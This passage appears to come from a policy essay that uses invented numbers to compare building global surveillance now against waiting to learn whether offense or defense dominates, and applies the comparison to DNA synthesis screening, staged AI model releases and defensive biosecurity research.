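Deciding early makes sense when today's decision-makers are likely to choose better than later ones would. This may be true of the rules for an emergency surveillance system, because governments can negotiate them more fairly before anyone knows which country will be strongest or most frightened. It is less likely to be true of the decision to build the system, which depends on facts about attack and defense that people are still learning.

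## A worked comparison of acting and waiting

A government that delays building global surveillance may learn enough to make a better decision, or it may lose the chance to decide. The following example compares these possibilities using invented numbers, since nobody has measured the quantities involved. It assumes that one planner acts for the whole world and does not discount the future.

The planner puts the probability p that the world is offense-dominant at 70%. On a scale where 100 is a future that is both safe and free and 0 is a catastrophe, decentralized defense is worth 100 if defense dominates and 0 if offense does. Centralized security is worth 40 in either case, because it prevents the catastrophe but takes away much of people's freedom and could be taken over by people who would abuse it.

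A planner who had to choose now and would never learn more would centralize, because centralizing would be worth 40 and decentralized defense would be worth 0.3 × 100 = 30.

### Waiting without losses

Now suppose the planner can hold off and find out which side has the advantage. In the meantime, people build air filters and vaccine factories, so they lose nothing if defense turns out to dominate. The planner then relies on decentralized defense if it will work and centralizes if it won't. If the delay does no harm, waiting is worth

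0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58

This is 28 more than the planner would get by never centralizing. Simple option value accounts for 10 of the 28, because a planner who could centralize later but learned nothing would do so and get 40 instead of 30. The other 18 is quasi-option value, which comes from the 30% of cases where defense dominates and a planner who learns this gets 100 instead of 40. By Traeger's rule, the planner should centralize now only if the gain over never centralizing exceeds the value of keeping the decision open. Here the gain is 10 and the value of keeping the decision open is 28, so the planner should wait.

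The example assumes that people build defenses while they wait. If they instead left buildings without filters, and this cut the payoff in a defense-dominant world from 100 to 80, the value of waiting would fall by 6.

### What delay can cost

If offense dominates, a planner who waits gets the 40 only if three things go right. There must be no catastrophe in the meantime, the option to centralize must survive, and whoever is in charge must use it. Let h be the chance of a catastrophe during the wait if offense dominates, s the chance that the option survives, and a the chance that people use it when they need it. The chance that all goes well is

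k = (1 − h) × s × a

and waiting is worth 30 + 28k. This beats 40 only if k exceeds 10/28, or about 0.36.

| Case | h | s | a | k | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 46.1 | Wait |
| Unfavorable | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 36.7 | Centralize |

The planner needs all three to go right, so moderate risks add up quickly. If each has a 71% chance of going right, the planner is indifferent between waiting and centralizing.

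In the favorable case, waiting stays better if h rises to 44%, or if either s or a falls to 50%, as long as the other two values don't change. In the unfavorable case, waiting would still be worth only 38.4 even if there were no chance of a catastrophe during the wait, because the option to centralize would probably expire or go unused.

The losses also limit how long the planner should wait to learn more. Suppose that a is 80% and that, if offense dominates, each year brings a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of losing the option to centralize. Then k falls below 0.36 after about 11 years, so the planner should wait for a research program that will settle the question in eight years, but not for one that will take fifteen.

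### How likely offense dominance is

The threshold for k depends heavily on p. In the table, waiting without losses means that k is 1.

| Probability of offense dominance | Decentralized defense | Waiting without losses | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | k must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 20 | No minimum |
| 0.6 | 40 | 64 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 58 | 10 | 18 | 0.36 |
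| 0.8 | 20 | 52 | 20 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 46 | 30 | 6 | 0.83 |

At a probability of 0.5, the planner would hold off even without expecting to learn anything. Traeger gives a similar variation on his project that costs 1, in which the good payoff is only 1.5. The project then loses 0.25 on average, so it is not worth starting today. Learning is still valuable, but the planner can make the right choice without considering it.

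Quasi-option value is highest at p = 0.6, where the planner is undecided between the two strategies, and it shrinks as the planner becomes surer that offense dominates. At p = 0.9, learning is worth only 6 even if delay does no harm, and waiting is better only if k is at least 0.83. Waiting is better for p below about 0.78 with the delay losses of the favorable case, and below about 0.66 with those of the unfavorable case.

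The value of 40 for centralized security matters just as much. It combines a forecast of how governments would use their power with a judgment about how bad life under constant surveillance would be. If the value were 50, centralizing now would be almost as good as waiting in the favorable case, where waiting would be worth 50.2. Someone who put the value below 30 would never centralize without further evidence. Two people who agree on every fact about attack and defense could therefore still disagree about whether to wait.

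### If people can dismantle surveillance

So far, centralizing has been permanent. Let r be the chance that people dismantle the surveillance system if defense proves dominant, after allowing for the harm it does before they succeed. They would then have 100 instead of 40, so centralizing is worth

40 + 0.3 × 60 × r = 40 + 18r

| Chance of dismantling, r | Value of centralizing | k must exceed |
|---|---|---|
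| 0 | 40 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 41.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 44.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 58 | 1 |

If people could always dismantle the system at once, centralizing would be as good as waiting without losses. In the favorable case, waiting is better only if r is below 34%. With a discount rate of 3%, that is a yearly chance of reversal of about 1.5%. The history of national governments suggested a range from just under 1% to about 10% for a new system, so it does not show whether waiting is better.

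If the planner centralizes first, later information is worth 18r, because the planner can use it only by dismantling the system. If the planner waits and can still centralize, the information is worth 18, but it is worth nothing if the option to centralize has expired. The possibility of learning more therefore favors whichever choice is easier to undo.

The same comparison works between these extremes. Suppose s and a are the same whichever side has the advantage, and h is below about 36%, so a planner who waited and learned nothing would still try to centralize. Information then prevents an unnecessary surveillance system, but only if the attempt to build it would have succeeded. The information is worth 18 × s × a, which is 11.5 in the favorable case and 5.4 in the unfavorable one. The prospect of learning is a reason to wait if s × a is greater than r, and a reason to centralize if it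 is smaller.

In the unfavorable case with permanent surveillance, for example, learning favors waiting by 5.4, but the losses from delay are larger, so centralizing is still better by 3.3 overall.

Being able to dismantle surveillance is an advantage only if people tend to do it in the right circumstances. If they also have probability m of dismantling it when offense dominates, centralizing is worth 40 + 18r − 28m. If they are equally likely to dismantle it in either case, that value becomes 40 − 10r, which is less than the value of a permanent system.

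### Imperfect evidence

In a two-period model, the planner usually learns the whole truth before choosing again. Fisher and Hanemann made their lake model more realistic by letting the planner learn only part of it in each period. To see how much partial learning matters, suppose the planner who waits gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, whichever side has the advantage.

In the favorable case, a signal that is wrong one time in five lowers the value of waiting from 46.1 to 40.6, barely above the 40 from centralizing now. If offense dominates, a wrong signal leads the planner to keep relying on decentralized defense, which accounts for 3.2 of the drop. If defense dominates, a wrong signal leads the planner to try to centralize unnecessarily, with a 64% chance of succeeding (s × a), which accounts for the other 2.3.

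The signal has to be right at least 78% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile. If it is right less than 58% of the time, it is worth nothing, because a planner who had waited would try to centralize regardless of what it indicated. A later government that wants surveillance for its own purposes does the same kind of damage as a false alarm.

A planner who has already centralized could also use an 80% signal to decide whether to dismantle the system. The signal would be worth 8.8r, compared with 18r for certainty. Waiting in the favorable case is then better only if r is below 7%, compared with 34% under perfect information. The argument for waiting is therefore quite fragile if the evidence will be ambiguous and surveillance has even a small chance of ending.

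A recent experiment suggests how much a single study can teach. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and let some of them use AI models from mid-2025. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results, and the median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% with only the internet.

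The result surprised most of them but changed their view of the danger only slightly. They had also estimated the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 30 left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

For one person, a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is about what a signal that is right 60% of the time would justify. With such a weak signal, waiting would be worth only 35.1 in the favorable case. But if 15 such studies had independent errors, the majority would be right about 79% of the time, which is just enough. However, studies of the same question often share their mistakes, and newer models have since surpassed the ones this study tested. A positive result might be more informative. If a later trial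 found that AI made success five times as likely, the median respondent would raise the estimate to 0.7%.

### The price of keeping both options open

Some measures would slow proliferation without committing the world to either strategy. Such a measure is worth at most the difference in value between the planner's best choice with it and the best choice without it. In the unfavorable case, suppose a measure raises s from 0.5 to 0.9 and cuts h from 0.2 to 0.1. The value of waiting then rises from 36.7 to 43.6. Without the measure, the planner would centralize and get 40, so the measure is worth at most 3.6.

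| Change in the unfavorable case | Value of waiting | Most it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 0 |
| h falls to 0.1 | 37.6 | 0 |
| s rises to 0.9 | 42.1 | 2.1 |
| h falls to 0.1 and s rises to 0.9 | 43.6 | 3.6 |
| a rises to 0.9 | 40.1 | 0.1 |
| All three changes | 50.4 | 10.4 |

Reducing the chance of a catastrophe during the wait is worth nothing alone, because the planner would still centralize rather than wait. It is worth 1.5 if another measure has already preserved the option to centralize. Raising a to 0.9 adds almost nothing by itself but adds 6.8 once the other two changes have been made. Agreeing in advance on the rules for an emergency system would be one way to raise a. An official who valued each measure separately might therefore reject a package that was well worth having.

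The value of the measure that changes h and s also depends on r, the chance that people dismantle unnecessary surveillance. If r is above 20%, centralizing is worth more than 43.6 and the planner gains nothing from the measure. In the favorable case, the planner is already waiting, so even small improvements help, and each percentage point added to s is worth 0.2.

If the difference between 0 and 100 were worth only one year of the world's economic output, which is more than $110 trillion, then 3.6 would be worth about $4 trillion. Few real measures would cost close to that much, so the harder question is usually whether a measure changes s or h as much as its advocates expect.

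Bostrom argues that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would plausibly reduce the risk of the "easy nukes" type by only 5 or 10%. A new weapon might let each user kill a million people or a billion, so nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If h were 0.2, this reduction would lower it to about 0.18 or 0.19.

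### DNA screening

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the best-developed measure of this kind. It makes attacks less likely now, which lowers h. It also keeps control over a material that attackers need, which helps preserve the option to centralize.

The closest published estimates of its effect come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, governments required DNA companies to screen customers and orders, and AI companies kept their most capable models closed and protected them against attempts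 to bypass their safeguards.

Over ten years, 1.25% a year adds up to about 12%, and 0.4% to about 4%. Neither figure can be used as an estimate of h, because an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be far smaller than the catastrophe in the example, and the experts were not assuming that offense dominates. The first difference makes the forecasts too high, and the second makes them too low. The proportional reduction of 68% may be more useful. If the measures lowered h by that proportion, from 0.2 to 0.064, waiting in the unfavorable case would be worth 37.9, and the planner would still centralize. The benefit would have to come mainly from s, which the survey did not cover.

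Actual policy is more limited than the measures the experts considered. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House issued a policy on November 5, 2026, that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

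But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers who sell only to these customers have little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Covering half of all orders might therefore stop far fewer than half of attacks. Two bills in Congress could extend the rules to all suppliers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American companies that make DNA have signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter calling for such a law.

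A national law would not cover foreign suppliers who do not sell to Americans. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins also argues that American rules could spread screening further, because foreign companies would adopt it to keep access to the American market. This would avoid the slow negotiations that Bostrom expects a global agreement to require.

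Screening is also easy to undo. A later administration can revise the American policy, which calls for a review at least every four years. This is useful if screening proves unnecessary, but officials could also let it lapse while attackers are still learning, so a planner should not assume that today's screening will preserve s for decades.

### Staged release of AI models

An AI developer can release a new model in stages, first to security teams and approved researchers, then to everyone. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers already restrict certain cybersecurity and biology products to vetted organizations. A staged release raises s by slowing the spread of capabilities that nobody can take back. It may also improve the evidence, because defenders can test a model before attackers have it.

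For specialized biological tools, much of the opportunity to stage releases has passed. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those high-risk tools were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Staging the release of the next tool won't affect copies of tools already released, but it may still be useful because the next tool may be more dangerous.

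Restricting access can also weaken defense. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology. In the favorable case, raising p by one percentage point lowers the value of waiting by 0.77, almost four times the gain from raising s by one point. A staged release that preserves the option to centralize may therefore do net harm if it keeps hospitals and small software teams from protecting themselves, which is a good reason to give many defenders early access.

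### Defensive research

Defensive research, by contrast, can change the offense-defense balance. If better filters and vaccines lowered p from 0.7 to 0.65, waiting in the unfavorable case would be worth 41.2, and the planner would no longer centralize. The research would be worth 1.2 to this planner even if h, s and a stayed the same.

Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He thinks this could help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because it matters whether protection arrives first. In the example, though, research can lower p only if a workable defense exists.

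*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broad US program for preventing biological attacks, detecting them, identifying who was responsible, and responding and recovering. A detection system that catches outbreaks early limits the damage, and its records also show the planner how often attackers try and how well defenses work. In the favorable case, raising the accuracy of the planner's signal from 80% to 90% is worth 2.8.

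A planner can support such research without knowing p, because it is useful whether or not anyone builds global surveillance. The case for screening and staged release does depend on p, because they are worth most to a planner who is going to wait.

### Which numbers are guesswork

Some inputs have at least a little evidence behind them. The delay before open AI models match closed ones is evidence for s, though it covers only software. National reversals are a starting point for estimating r. There is almost no such evidence for a, because no government has ever had to decide whether to set up worldwide surveillance in response to a clear threat.

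Forecasts of h vary widely. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasters who had predicted the laboratory trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18%, not much different from the rest. The range narrowed considerably after forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something, but people can also converge on a number because others chose it.

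Expertise is not a reliable guide either. Virologists made the worst predictions about the trial. Their median forecast for the group that used AI was 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An estimate of h or s could be out of date before a government finished debating it.

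There are better ways to estimate h than asking for a single number. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides an attack into stages and estimates six quantities from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. A planner could estimate h in the same way. But the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that uncertain data and the importance of hands-on skill make it hard to establish a credible baseline for biological risk. The experts it consulted still thought that layered defenses, including DNA screening and controls on access to AI models, could reduce the risk now.

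The planner does not always need precise inputs. Suppose h could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, and s and a anywhere from 40% to 90%. Then k lies between 0.11 and 0.77. Across that whole range, waiting is better if p is 0.6, and centralizing is better if p is 0.9. If p is 0.7, waiting could be worth anything from 33.1 to 51.5, and the better choice depends on the values guessed for h, s and a.

A planner who thought the favorable and unfavorable cases equally likely should use the average value of k, which is 0.41. Waiting would then be worth 41.4, slightly more than centralizing. Learning which case holds before deciding would be worth another 1.6, because the planner could then centralize in the unfavorable case. Research on how fast dangerous capabilities spread, or on how governments behave in emergencies, can therefore be valuable even if we learn nothing from it about the offense-defense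 balance.

The values of h, s and a should all describe a world in which offense dominates, because that is where the planner needs to centralize. Techniques may spread faster in such a world, and frightened governments may find it easier or harder to agree. Estimating s from technologies that defenders have handled well will probably understate the risk of waiting.

The example also assumes that surveillance works as soon as the planner chooses it, which favors centralizing. Suppose instead that building the system takes as long as the wait and carries the same risk of catastrophe if offense dominates. In the unfavorable case, centralizing now is worth 34.4. Waiting first and building later is worth 35.4, even though it means facing that risk twice, so waiting becomes the better choice. A measure that lowers h would also protect people during construction, so it would be useful even to a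 planner who had already decided to centralize.
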